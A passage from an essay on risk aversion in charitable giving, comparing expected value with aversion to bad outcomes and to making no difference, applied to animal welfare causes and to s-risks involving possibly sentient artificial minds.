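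Greaves and colleagues argue that risk aversion about the difference one makes can't be an expression of benevolence. They don't claim that caring about one's own difference is always wrong. Someone might reasonably want her life to be meaningful, and a person who maximises the expected difference she makes avoids these problems. Their conclusion about risk aversion seems right, and it weakens what looks like the easiest way to refuse the donor's long shot. The donor may prefer the rival because she wants to know that she helped someone, but she can't say that her preference is best for those who suffer.

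### Comparing causes

*How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, tests how much these attitudes matter when choosing among real causes. It applies Buchak's rule to eight possible states of the world, which combine three uncertainties: whether egg-laying hens are sentient and suffering immensely, whether shrimp are, and whether an existential catastrophe destroys the value of the future. Three further models apply risk aversion to the difference a donation makes.

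The two kinds of aversion can lead to opposite choices. Rethink Priorities' *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience* compares helping humans, chickens and shrimp. Shrimp are extremely numerous but may not be sentient. Expected value and aversion to the worst outcomes both heavily favour shrimp over humans, while aversion to achieving nothing favours humans over shrimp. Chickens, which are numerous and probably sentient, rank above both under all three approaches. Rethink Priorities doesn't recommend any of these attitudes.

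Many s-risks resemble the shrimp case, because the possible victims are artificial minds that might not be able to suffer. Suppose the donor thinks the catastrophe's victims have only a 1-in-10 chance of being sentient. Her programme's expected value falls from 10⁷ to 10⁶ units, and its value to someone averse to bad outcomes falls from about 2 × 10⁷ to 2 × 10⁶. Both figures are still well above the rival's 10⁵. If she is averse to making no difference, the same doubt cuts the programme's value by a factor of 100, from 0.1 to 0.001.
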